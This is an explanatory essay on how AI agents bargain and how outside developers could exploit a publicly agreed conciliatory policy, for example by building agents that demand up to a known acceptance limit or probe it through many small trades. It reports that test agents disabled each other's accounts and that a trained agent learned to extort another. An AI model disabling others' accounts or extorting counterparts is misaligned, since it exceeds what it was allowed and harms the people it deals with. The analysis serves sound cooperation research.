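# How outside developers could exploit publicly agreed conciliatory bargaining policies for AI agents

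## Why AI developers might agree on bargaining policies

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision, and these tasks now include negotiation. In December 2025, Anthropic let its Claude agents trade personal belongings on behalf of about seventy people. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, *Who Should Know What?*, 2026). Walmart uses agents from Pactum to settle minor purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026). Researchers who think about more powerful systems expect agents to bargain over larger things too, such as computing resources, legal settlements and relations between states.

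Agents from rival developers may fail to reach a deal that both sides would have preferred to no deal. One proposed remedy is for developers to agree in advance on compatible bargaining policies. Developers that join such an agreement are signatories, and all others are outsiders. If the agreed policy is to concede under pressure, and outsiders know it, an outsider could build an agent that makes hard demands to win those concessions. How serious this problem is depends on what the signatories agree to do, and describing that precisely requires a few ideas from bargaining theory.

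### Dividing 100 units

Two agents, A and B, have 100 units to divide. Each states a demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, both get nothing.

This is a bargaining problem, in which several agreements would benefit both sides but each side prefers a different one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines it more exactly as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, and it is an equilibrium if neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 meets both conditions. If B demands 40, A can do no better than demand 60, since asking for less wastes units and asking for more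 loses everything. But the same reasoning applies equally to 90–10 and 50–50, so the agents cannot work out from the rules of the game which division to expect.

The disagreement outcome is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Here it is zero for both. If A could instead earn 20 units elsewhere, it would have no reason to accept less than 20. A rule that equalises the gains from agreeing would then give A 60 and B 40, leaving each 40 better off than without a deal.

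A credible commitment is a restriction on one's own later choices that the other side can verify or has good reason to believe. If A can prove that it will refuse anything below 70, B has to choose between 30 and nothing, whereas B may expect A to relent if A only announces this. Sometimes the rules of a negotiation bind one side in this way. In one of the games that Erdogan and colleagues ran, a buyer and a seller knew each other's limits, and one of them made a single offer that the other could only accept or reject. With both agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, sellers took 97.3% of the gains in closed deals when they made the offer and 0.4% when they could only respond.

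### Why capable agents can still fail to agree

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, a March 2021 article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems, Stefan Torges argues that even very intelligent agents may fail to reach a deal when both can see that no deal is worse. He thinks the difficulty has little to do with bargaining skill, because many rules for choosing among acceptable deals are reasonable and rationality doesn't single one out. Aligning each system with its developer does not help either. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, both governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe yet came close to it.

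The standard small example is a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together but each prefers a different composer, and if they choose differently both evenings are spoiled. Stastny and colleagues use a lopsided version:

| | Second player: Bach | Second player: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First player: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

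An agent that maximises the total payoff picks Bach (a total of 5 against 4). An agent that maximises the lower of the two payoffs picks Stravinsky (2 against 1). An agent that maximises the product of the payoffs, a standard that goes back to the mathematician John Nash, would toss a shared coin to choose the concert. The coin gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5, while the product for either concert alone is 4. All three standards are impartial, because swapping the players' names changes nothing. But if the first player maximises the total and the second maximises the lower payoff, they go to different concerts and both get zero.

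Stastny and colleagues also trained simple learning agents on a repeated form of this game. Agents trained together did well. Agents trained separately did somewhat worse when they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse when they did not. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one outcome looks like cooperation, separate training did little harm. These were small games in which every agent knew the other's payoffs, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how common it is. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), written outside the Center on Long-Term Risk, similarly argues that agents without a shared understanding of values and norms will be prone to cooperation failures.

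Agents can share a standard of fairness and still disagree about facts, especially about each other's threats. Suppose A and B can fight over the 100 units, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 15 units by fighting. If both believe that A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects 45 from a fight and B expects 25, so many settlements would be better for both. But if A thinks its own chance of winning is 80% and B thinks its own is 60%, A expects 65 and B expects 45. Those expectations total 110, so no division of the 100 units can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

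*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) discusses the political scientist James Fearon's point that states have reasons to misrepresent what they know about their strength, which allows disagreements about strength to persist. Torges adds that such disagreements may persist even between very capable systems, because each starts from prior beliefs that its training happened to produce, and what it observes of the other may fit several explanations. A crude version of this problem has already appeared in testing. According to the trade-press report *When AI Agents Clash*, Anthropic put three Claude agents on the same software project with incompatible instructions and did not tell them about one another. The agents mistook the interference for deliberate obstruction and began disabling each other's accounts.

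Finally, agents may lock in incompatible demands. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the example of one agent committed to getting 50% of a resource and another to getting 70%. In the running example, they would demand a total of 120 units when only 100 exist, and both would get nothing. Clifton compares the incentive to commit to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. So each side has reason to commit early, perhaps before seeing what the other has done.

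Torges argues that an agent might refuse 30 units, even when refusing leaves it with none, because a disposition to refuse unfair offers protects it from exploitation. This disposition could come from training against many opponents, from imitating people who have it, or from a developer's deliberate choice.

Present systems do not fail in these ways very often in ordinary trading. Liang and Xu had flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts with one another, and all 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal. Erdogan and colleagues found more failures. They tested pairs of agents under tight message limits, where each agent knew that a profitable price existed but did not know the other side's price limit. Two copies of GPT-5.1 agreed 70% of the time with four messages, and two copies of Grok 4.7 agreed 80% of the time with six. Agents in these studies could not bind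 themselves in advance to a demand, the ability that Torges, Clifton and DiGiovanni worry about most. The case for an agreement between developers therefore rests largely on what future agents will be able to commit to.

### Why developers might find it easier than their systems

Torges thinks that leaving the problem to more capable future systems would probably just replace it with another bargaining problem. Two agents would need some way of choosing a standard of fairness, and since every way favours one of them, they would have to bargain over which to use. He allows that advanced systems might reason their way to principles both can accept, but sees no guarantee that training will favour such reasoning, and by then some systems may have commitments they cannot undo.

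He argues that developers today are better placed to agree, mainly because they don't know which rule will suit their later systems and so have little reason to hold out for a particular one. In the concert game, someone who knows they will have the first seat wants Bach, while someone who knows they will have the second wants Stravinsky. Someone with an equal chance of either seat values Bach at 2.5 on average, Stravinsky at 2 and a mismatch at zero. Two such people might still differ if one is more cautious, but they have far less to disagree about and just as much to lose from a mismatch.

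Torges adds that people tend to fear catastrophe more than they want an extra share of an enormous gain, which also favours settling. Torges also argues that negotiators who do not know the full range of possible deals have an incentive to explore it together, whereas better-informed negotiators would start competing for the deal that suits them best.

The argument from ignorance looks weaker now than it did in 2021, because developers can measure how their agents bargain. In Liang and Xu's contests between providers, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 66.7% of the gains when it was the buyer, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% when it was the seller. A developer with figures like these can guess whether it would benefit from a rule that rewards aggressive opening offers. But Liang and Xu expect the figures to change as providers update their models, so they are a much weaker guide to systems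 five years from now. Developers therefore still have some useful ignorance about future systems, though probably less about those closer to release.

Torges leaves open whether developers will manage to agree. In his simple model, they are themselves playing Bach or Stravinsky. If one developer is clearly ahead, it can choose first and the other will adapt. In a close race, each may commit before seeing the other's choice. If they release systems repeatedly, each may refuse to coordinate for a while in the hope that the other will give in. But he expects agreements to be largely self-enforcing once made, which matters for who joins and who stays out.

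### What they could agree on

Developers could avoid the whole problem by building a single system together. Torges would prefer that, but he suspects that the cost of merging teams and governing the result will push most of them towards separate systems with compatible features. They probably could not write the same decision rule directly into each system, since a trained model may contain its rules only implicitly. They would have to agree on things that shape the rule. He lists four:

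- a social welfare function, meaning a formula that ranks outcomes for everyone involved, for the systems to maximise jointly, along with policies for spotting and punishing departures from it;
- a procedure for high-stakes disputes, for instance one in which the agents report how each sees the situation, a fixed method combines the reports, and an agreed solution rule is applied to the result;
- common instructions for the people who train the systems, telling them which bargaining behaviour to approve;
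- written guidelines on how to behave in high-stakes bargaining, for systems that developers steer with natural-language instructions.

Nothing on this list requires a signatory to give in. Suppose the signatories adopt equal division for the 100 units. Their agents demand 50 and refuse anything less, so two signatories' agents settle at once. If an outsider's agent insists on 80, both sides get nothing. The signatory loses the 20 units it could have had by giving in, but its refusal leaves the outsider no reason to insist on 80.

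Suppose the signatories instead agree on a conciliatory policy, under which an agent whose demand clashes with the other side's lowers its own until the two fit. This also prevents conflict between signatories, and with outsiders too, but the outsider that insists on 80 now gets 80. Outsiders can exploit this agreement because it commits signatories to concede, which agreeing on a compatible standard does not. Torges regards a system that accepts every proposal as too exploitable for developers to want.

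The wording of a real policy could easily blur the line between setting a standard and promising to concede. A guideline that agents should split gains equally sets a standard, but one that they should avoid escalation in nearly all circumstances amounts to a promise to concede, even if its drafters didn't think of it that way. A welfare function could do either, depending on what the agreement requires an agent to do when the other side ignores it.

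### Whether any such agreement exists

As of late November 2026, there is no publicly reported agreement between AI developers on how their agents should bargain. A developer's published specification or a technical standards body's work might come closer to one than news coverage suggests, and a private understanding would not appear in public sources.

Developers have agreed on other things. On 29 September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to Antena 3's *Trump și giganții AI semnează un acord de autoreglementare*, it covers internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. In early November OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to recognise one standard instruction that websites can use to keep their content out of future model training, according to InfoCom's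 *Εκπαίδευση AI* (2026). In that case rivals agreed on a common technical convention, though they were not dividing anything among themselves.

Work on bargaining itself seems to be happening inside individual companies. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, citing unnamed Financial Times sources, reports that Anthropic is preparing negotiation norms for its own agents. The company has consulted law firms on how to represent a client without crushing the other party, and it wants to settle, among other things, how much an agent should distrust the AI it is negotiating with. Anthropic declined to comment.

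Some developers would probably not adopt even a published standard. In October 2026 Meta, Walmart, Stripe and the start-up Sierra announced an open protocol for how personal agents deal with businesses, but BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined. Emanuel Tewolde, who studies cooperation between AI agents at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that in an open ecosystem one cannot assume that every participant's agents receive the same moral instructions. He would rather redesign the rules under which agents interact.

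## When a conciliatory policy is exploitable

How much an outsider can extract from an agreement depends mainly on the policy's acceptance limit, which is the largest demand by the other side that the policy will accept. In the 100-unit game, suppose agent A has a limit of L and agent B will not move from its demand. If B demands L or less, A lowers its demand to what is left and the two settle. If B demands more than L, A refuses and both get nothing. An agent that insists on equal division has a limit of 50, and an agent that agrees to anything has a limit of 100.

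A conciliatory policy, under which an agent lowers its demand to avoid disagreement, can be quite safe. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and A opens by asking for 60, comes down when B objects, and never goes below 50. A concedes 10 units, but B cannot get more than half however hard it pushes. If A would instead go as low as 20, a partner that knows this does best by demanding exactly 80. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) suggests that people who realise they are facing a concessionary language model may rationally bargain more aggressively, though this is a conjecture, not a finding of the study.

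Torges thinks a system that accepts every proposal would be too exploitable for developers to want. It would let a developer avoid failed bargaining without anyone else's cooperation, but it would also make the developer less competitive. He adds that bargaining can still fail with any less accommodating system. For example, a system that concedes at most 80 can't reach a deal with an agent that insists on 90. Raising the limit prevents some of these failures but increases how much a determined outsider can take.

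### Three ways to end up with 20 units

One side exploits another when it gains a larger share because the other side's policy gives way, and no impartial standard of fairness supports that share. Both conditions matter because A can end up with 20 of the 100 units for different reasons.

In the plainest case, B is a hard-line agent. B binds itself to a demand of 80 with no argument behind it, and A accepts because 20 is better than nothing. The two agents are in identical positions, so no impartial standard gives B the larger share. Every division that uses up the 100 units maximises the total, including both 80–20 and 20–80, so maximising the total does not support one over another.

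Now suppose that B could earn 60 units elsewhere and A could earn nothing. Only 40 of the 100 units are a gain from dealing with each other. Splitting that gain equally or maximising the product of the two gains would give B 80 and A 20. A does badly because its alternatives are poor, not because B has exploited it. But if B invented its alternative and could earn nothing elsewhere, the same rules would give each side 50, so B's extra 30 units would be exploitation. If B sincerely overestimates its alternative, the definition doesn't settle whether this is exploitation, because the two sides disagree about a fact rather than a standard.

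B may also hold a different standard of fairness. Suppose the 100 units come from a joint project to which B contributed 80% of the inputs. B thinks shares should follow contributions, and would think so even if A had contributed the 80%. A believes in equal division but accepts 20 units to avoid a breakdown. B has gained from A's conciliatory policy, but an impartial standard supports B's share, so A has compromised in an honest disagreement.

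DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022) use a narrower test in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*. They choose one fair payoff as a benchmark and ask whether an opponent has an incentive to hold the agent below it. Their example is a version of Chicken. If both players yield, each gets 0.5. If only one yields, it gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. If neither yields, both get nothing. An agent that only learns the best response will yield to an opponent that never yields, and will get 0.25 in every round, whereas taking turns would give each player an average of 0.625.

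DiGiovanni and Tewari derive the fair payoff from an egalitarian rule, which maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee itself. A single benchmark is easier to apply than a family of standards, but under this one the partner who believes in dividing gains by contribution would count as an exploiter, even though that partner never accepted the egalitarian rule. Signatories could reasonably apply such a benchmark among themselves, but applying it to outsiders assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

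### Agents with one standard and agents with several

Stastny and colleagues gave an early formal account of honest disagreement between AI agents and the downsides of overcoming it. They use welfare functions to distinguish reasonable demands from unreasonable ones. In their lopsided concert game, the two players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, and 2 each if both choose Stravinsky. A different impartial standard favors each concert.

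They contrast this with a game that has two possible agreements, with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, and the second player prefers (1, 11) by one unit. But that agreement has a much lower total (12 against 25) and minimum (1 against 10), and no impartial welfare function would favour it. A second player that holds out for it is making a hard-line demand, whatever reasons it gives.

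The experiments used an adapted version of an existing tit-for-tat algorithm. Each agent learns a cooperative policy, which maximises a chosen welfare function, and a punishment policy, which minimises the partner's reward. During play, the agent compares the partner's moves with those that cooperation required. If the partner has profited by departing from them, the agent punishes it for a while. The welfare function was the total payoff for some agents, and the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality between the players' recent rewards for others.

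The agents repeatedly played the concert game and a grid game where coins appear in pairs. Both players must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and one gains more from it than the other. Each player can collect a disagreement coin of its own colour without the other's help. Always taking cooperation coins gives the highest total payoff. An agent that dislikes inequality prefers that the disadvantaged player sometimes take a disagreement coin, without retaliation.

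As the previous section reported, agents that had trained separately did badly together when they held different standards. In the coin game, an agent with a single standard also punished some of its partner's moves as defection, although the partner was following a different impartial standard. Presumably an agent that cared only about the total payoff treated collecting a disagreement coin as cheating. In the concert game, where nobody gains from a mismatch, the agents did not make this mistake, but they had no way of responding to the disagreement either. An appendix proves that punishment can make matters much worse. In some repeated games, if two agents each punish any departure from their own standard forever, each can end up with no more than it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. This result matters for any agreement that obliges signatories to retaliate.

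Conflicting standards can arise even if nobody chooses them. Stastny and colleagues also trained agents with LOLA, a method in which an agent considers how its moves will affect its partner's learning and the developer specifies no welfare function. Agents from separate training runs of the concert game settled on different concerts, then clashed when paired with each other.

Their remedy was to give each agent a set of standards. The agent starts with one and picks again from the set if it finds that its partner is merely following a different standard. It punishes only when the partner's behaviour looks like real defection. In the repeated concert game, coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common.

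The results in the coin game were similar. The researchers scored each pair of players on a scale where 0 is as bad as no cooperation and 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the standards. When the first player accepted only the total as a standard, the pair scored 0.82 if the second player did the same, 0.12 if the second player accepted only the version with the inequality penalty, and 0.69 if the second player accepted both. When both players accepted both standards, the pair scored 0.91.

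The worst pairing seems to have done well when the seats were reversed, at 0.92, with the inequality-averse agent first and the total-maximiser second. A likely explanation is that each agent's standard then favoured its partner, so neither claimed anything the other wanted to withhold. If so, most of the harm from conflicting standards occurs when each agent holds the standard that favours itself.

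These results come from an easy setting, because the researchers wrote the list of possible standards themselves. Recognising an unfamiliar standard in a real negotiation would be much harder.

Language models have trouble with the same kind of game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. In scenarios structured like the concert game, models that couldn't communicate chose the same option in only 47% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if two players chose at random between two options. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, chose its own favourite option in every round, while people usually end up taking turns. So flexibility would be useful to agents built on language models.

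### What flexibility costs

An agent that accepts two standards will end up following the one standard an inflexible partner accepts. Suppose the first player in the concert game accepts either concert and the second accepts only Stravinsky. The first player picks again after every mismatch, until it picks Stravinsky. It then gets 2 in every round, instead of the 4 it could have had at the other concert.

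The table extends this to all four pairings. It assumes that an open agent picks each standard with equal probability, and it leaves out the few mismatched rounds at the start. The figures are derived from the rules of the game, not from experiments.

| | Second player open to both standards | Second player accepts only Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First player open to both standards | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
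| First player accepts only Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player does better by being inflexible if its partner is flexible, but if both are inflexible, both get nothing. Developers deciding how flexible to make their agents are therefore playing a game of Chicken. Stastny and colleagues remark that adding standards to the set an agent accepts is a weak Pareto improvement, meaning that neither side loses by it. In the table, this holds when the partner accepts only one standard. But when the partner accepts both, the first player lowers its own payoff from 4 to 3 by becoming flexible.

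The experiments showed the benefit of flexibility, since open agents coordinated with partners that single-standard agents could not work with, but Stastny and colleagues inferred the risk of exploitation from how the agents choose their standards. No agent in the experiments looked for weaknesses in its partner. The inflexible partner always followed an impartial standard, so by the definition above it got its way without exploiting anyone. The coin game scores could not have shown exploitation anyway. They measure how well the pair did under whichever standard fits the outcome best, so a pair in which the same agent always yields can score 1.

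Stastny and colleagues also give a general argument, which is easiest to see in the concert game. Suppose the first player's policy is its half of the Bach equilibrium and the second player's is its half of the Stravinsky equilibrium. Neither can get more from this clash than it would get by joining the other's equilibrium, so the first player gets at most 2 and the second at most 1. If the first player becomes flexible enough to settle on Stravinsky, the second player gets 2. A second player that would have accepted Bach for a payoff of 1 then has a reason to hold out for Stravinsky. The first player's policy is therefore no longer part of an equilibrium in which they go to Bach, which is what Stastny and colleagues mean by calling it exploitable. Their sense is broader than the one defined above because it includes cases where an impartial standard supports the second player's gain.

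In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a wide range of fixed strategies, until it could work out its opponent's strategy during a game and adapt. They then froze this agent and trained a new one solely against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, getting it to cooperate while taking the larger share of the reward. The game treats both players alike, so no impartial standard supports the unequal split.

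When Weis and colleagues then trained two extorting agents against each other, both became more cooperative. This is encouraging for agents that keep learning, but a publicly agreed policy stays fixed, like the frozen agent, at least until the signatories revise it. An outsider can train against it until then.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) seems to locate the danger in inflexibility instead, warning that an agent that commits to a fixed cooperative course may lose out to others that adapt to it. The two accounts are compatible because a conciliatory policy is flexible about the division it accepts but always willing to yield, and an outsider profits from knowing this.

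### A sincere standard that favours its holder

The definition is hardest to apply to a partner that believes in its standard and also benefits from it. We should expect this case in the concert game, since the first player gains if they maximise the total payoff and the second gains if they maximise the lower payoff. If the second player gives way and they go to Bach, the first player has not exploited it, because an impartial standard supports the outcome. This is true even if the first player is cynical and appeals to the total only to get its payoff of 4.

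That may seem too lenient, especially as people's beliefs about fairness tend to follow their interests. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate under a rule that failure to settle led to a strike, which cost both sides. The negotiators' judgements of a fair outcome favoured their own side, and the size of this bias strongly predicted how long the strikes lasted. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments showing that the bias causes impasses, that it comes from evaluating information selectively, and that correcting it makes impasses less common. It also reviews a field study that found the same bias in pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. A developer could produce a similar effect on purpose by training an agent to believe in whichever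 standard usually favours it.

Several games together give a better test than one, because an impartial standard stays the same when the players change places. Suppose an agent plays the concert game once in each seat, against a partner that always gives way. If the agent maximises the total payoff both times, it gets 4 in the first seat and 1 in the second, and both agents average 2.5. If it maximises the lower payoff both times, both average 2. But if it appeals to the total in the first seat and to the lower payoff in the second, it averages 3 and its partner averages 1.5. No single impartial standard supports both choices, though each choice is supported by one. Over the pair of games this is exploitation, even if the agent believed what it said each time. GPT-4's habit of always choosing its own favourite would fail the test if it held in both seats.

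The test requires a record of play in different positions. A new outsider has no record, and an agent that only sells never shows what it would accept as a buyer. A signatory may therefore have to set its acceptance limit without knowing what kind of partner it faces. Suppose some partners sincerely believe they deserve 60 of the 100 units and refuse anything less, while the rest demand whatever the limit allows. With a limit of 50, the signatory gets 50 from the opportunists and nothing from the sincere partners. With a limit of 60, it gets 40 from everyone. The higher limit gives the signatory more on average if more than a fifth of partners are sincere. But this calculation assumes the mix of partners is fixed, and outsiders who know the limit is 60 have a good reason to build agents that demand 60.

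## How an outside developer extracts concessions

Suppose a group of developers agrees on a policy for how their agents divide 100 units with another agent. If the two agents fail to agree, both get nothing. Each signatory's agent asks for 50. If the other agent insists on more, the signatory's agent gives way, but only up to an acceptance limit of 80, which leaves it with 20. Two signatories' agents settle at 50 each without needing the concession.

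An outsider reads the agreement and builds an agent bound to demand 80 of 100 units. A signatory's agent that meets it can take the remaining 20 or get nothing, so it takes them. The outsider gets 30 units more than if it had asked for half, all at the signatory's expense. This is a clear case of exploitation because no impartial standard supports the larger share.

The outsider makes this gain only if five premises hold:

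- The outsider learns the acceptance limit.
- It can bind its agent credibly.
- Signatories treat outsiders as they treat each other.
- Signatories keep the policy after losing by it.
- The gain exceeds what the outsider loses through missed trade, reprisals and clashes with other hard-line agents.

The argument also relies on an older idea from economics, that a party can do better in bargaining by making itself unable to give way.

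### The advantage of tying one's own hands

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which exceeds what he would pay for the house, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

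Schelling thought negotiators often do something similar, though an observer can seldom tell whether they do it deliberately. Union leaders stir up their members before wage talks, and then cannot settle for less than they demanded without losing their positions. A government negotiates under a law that the legislature has no time to change. A buyer can also send an agent whose instructions are hard to change, as long as the seller can see that they are. An outside developer that releases an agent with a fixed demand uses this last method.

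Schelling then considered a culture in which anyone can make an offer final by adding "cross my heart". If both sides know each other's limits, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. In the running example, the signatories moved first by publishing their policy before the outsider built its agent. They still lose, because they committed to giving way.

He also considered a population in which only some people regard the oath as binding. Those people have the advantage when they bargain with the rest, because only they can commit themselves. The signatories have put themselves in the weaker group. However firmly their agents ask for 50, an outsider who has read the agreement knows that they will lower their demand.

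Schelling listed several risks of this tactic. Either side may be able to use it, and neither can be sure how strong a commitment is. A party may also commit to a position that the other side cannot accept. For example, an outsider that commits to demanding 85 from an agent with a limit of 80 gets nothing.

### Appointing a tougher agent

Strategic delegation means choosing a representative whose aims differ from one's own, because of how the other side will react. In Schelling's example, a car insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has to protect its reputation for later claims.

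Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analysed this mathematically for two competing firms. Each firm has an owner, who cares only about profit, and a manager, who decides how much to produce. Before production starts, each owner chooses a weight α and rewards the manager according to

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue.

If α is 1, the manager maximises profit. If α is lower, the manager acts as though production were cheaper than it is, and produces more. A rival manager who knows this expects a lower price and cuts output, which raises the first owner's profit.

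Suppose the two firms have equal costs, and profits are scaled so that each firm earns 100 when both managers maximise profit. Fershtman and Judd's formulas imply that an owner can earn 112.5 by making its manager more aggressive if the rival's manager still maximises profit. This reduces the rival's profit to 56.25. The rival's owner has the same incentive, and when both owners act on it, each earns 72.

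Aggression helps here because the rival responds by retreating. Fershtman and Judd found that restraint helps instead when firms sell similar but not identical products and compete on price. A manager who raises prices encourages the rival to raise them too, so owners pay their managers to hold back sales. An outsider would likewise gain nothing from a tougher agent if signatories answered hard demands with hard demands.

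Fershtman and Judd also considered an owner who orders its manager to produce a fixed quantity. The rival cannot gain by becoming more aggressive, because this manager will not react. But the manager cannot react to changes in the market either, so an owner who is uncertain about demand will want a more flexible arrangement. Signatories face a similar choice. An outsider cannot exploit an agent that always insists on 50, but that agent also cannot adjust when a partner has a good reason to want 60.

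The comparison with firms understates the danger when both sides are aggressive. Two aggressive managers still earn their owners 72 each, but two agents bound to demand 80 get nothing from each other.

*AI Mediators* (2025) applies the same kind of two-stage analysis to AI agents. Each player first chooses an agent to represent it. The payoffs then depend on how the chosen agents interact, and can include costs such as training. In these terms, the outsider's demand for 80 is a design decision that its developer makes before negotiation begins and weighs against the cost of building the agent.

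### Programs that respond to other programs

AI agents might be able to make commitments that Schelling's house buyer could not, because one agent's demand could depend on the rule the other follows. This possibility is central to DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining. In the model, each agent chooses a program, a procedure that uses information about the other agent's program to decide what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails.

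The model has two phases, separated by the time T when both agents first know which program the other has committed to. Before T, an agent can commit to a program or rule some programs out. It can also choose whether to find out what the other agent has committed to, or spend the time thinking and developing new ways to commit. After T, the agents report their demands. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. If not, each agent follows its program's instructions for a failed negotiation, which could range from leaving the resource alone to starting a conflict.

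DiGiovanni gives a simplified example of a program that demands everything if it can prove the other program would eventually accept this. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if the two programs disagree.

This program would get only 50 against the signatories in the running example, because their agents never accept a demand for 100. With a small change, the program could look for the largest demand it can prove the other side will accept, make that demand if it is above 50, and otherwise insist on 50. It would then find the signatories' limit and demand 80, which they would accept.

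The table compares this searching program with an agent that always demands 80. The figures follow from the example's rules, provided the searching program can read the other agent's program correctly.

| Opponent | Outsider always demands 80 | Outsider searches for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory's agent with a limit of 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Agent that insists on 50 | 0 | 50 |
| A copy of the outsider's agent | 0 | 50 |

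The searching program does at least as well in every row as the agent that always demands 80, but it puts less pressure on a signatory that can still change its policy. If that signatory lowers its limit to 50 before T, the searching program settles for an equal split and the signatory gets 50 instead of 20. The same change would leave the signatory with nothing against the agent that always demands 80. The searching program therefore works best against policies that are already fixed, and a published agreement may well be one.

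DiGiovanni lists several simplifications in the model. Commitments are fully credible, neither side has private information, and only two agents interact at a time, so reputation plays no explicit part. The model also leaves out the choices of human developers. Reputation and developers' choices matter here because an outside developer decides to build the hard-line agent and may later suffer for its reputation. The model shows how an agent could detect and use a willingness to yield, but not whether a developer would find this worthwhile.

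### Why a promise to back down invites higher demands

Developers might hope to prevent clashes by having agents lower their demands only when the demands conflict. In a research agenda on preventing conflict between AIs, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers agents that demand 60% of a resource unless they verify that the other side has made an incompatible commitment. It warns that an agent might reject this policy, because an opponent who knows the agent will withdraw its demand has a reason to demand more.

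DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* describes a case in which B's program makes an initial demand and lowers it if it conflicts with A's. This gives A an incentive to write its own program to demand more from any program of this kind. A high demand would normally risk leaving A with nothing, but because B has promised to lower its own demand, A can demand more without risk, up to B's acceptance limit.

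B can foresee this and may decide not to make the promise. Suppose promising to back down would leave B with 20 units. If B instead insists on 60, it gets 60 when A has left enough room and nothing when A has not. Insisting is better on average if B thinks the chance of such a clash is below two thirds. If B thinks the chance is one half, it would expect 30 units from insisting and would do so even though half of its negotiations would fail.

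DiGiovanni argues that even agents capable of elaborate conditional commitments have no guaranteed way to avoid conflict, though he does not claim that conflict is inevitable or that risking it is always rational. He also thinks that statements such as "Bob doesn't want to be exploited" explain too little on their own, and that it is better to ask what each agent expects to happen under each commitment it could make. The running example gives this kind of explanation. The outsider demands 80 because it expects the signatory to accept, and it needs no hostile motive to do so.

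### Learning the acceptance limit

A published agreement might not contain a number. If developers agree on training methods or written guidelines, as Torges suggests, the limit may exist only in how the trained agents behave. The outsider would have to estimate it, and would lose far more by guessing too high than too low. If the true limit is 80, demanding 75 gives up 5 units, while demanding 85 loses all 80.

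Not knowing the limit can make even a greedy outsider cautious. Suppose it thinks the limit is equally likely to be 60, 70, 80 or 90. A demand for 60 always succeeds. A demand for 70 succeeds three times in four and earns 52.5 on average, and a demand for 80 succeeds half the time and earns 40. The outsider does best by demanding 60, so its gain over an equal split falls from 30 units to 10.

But an outsider may be able to find the limit by experiment. If a signatory's agent handles thousands of small purchases, the outsider can try different demands, risking little each time, before binding its own agent to one. Fershtman and Judd similarly argue that rival managers would presumably learn each other's true incentives through repeated dealings.

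Signatories may even have a reason to reveal the limit themselves. Schelling noted that when someone's worst acceptable deal is still much better than no deal, their main concern may be to stop the other side from mistakenly committing to an impossible demand. For example, a signatory that will accept as little as 20 units does not want to face an agent locked into demanding 90.

This premise is therefore likely to hold for a public policy that governs frequent, low-stakes dealings, but less so for rare disputes with very high stakes, where an outsider gets few chances to experiment and a wrong guess could be disastrous.

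### Binding the agent credibly

Schelling pointed out that the seller can find the third party to the house buyer's bet and offer a modest payment to cancel it, threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. If everyone involved can join the negotiation, the bet gives the buyer no advantage.

An outside developer has a similar problem because it can normally update its agent. A signatory that faces a demand for 80 could refuse, contact the developer and wait for a better offer. To prevent this, the developer would have to give up control of the demand, ensure that any change would come too late to help the signatory, or stake its reputation on never changing the demand. Each option would also make mistakes harder to correct.

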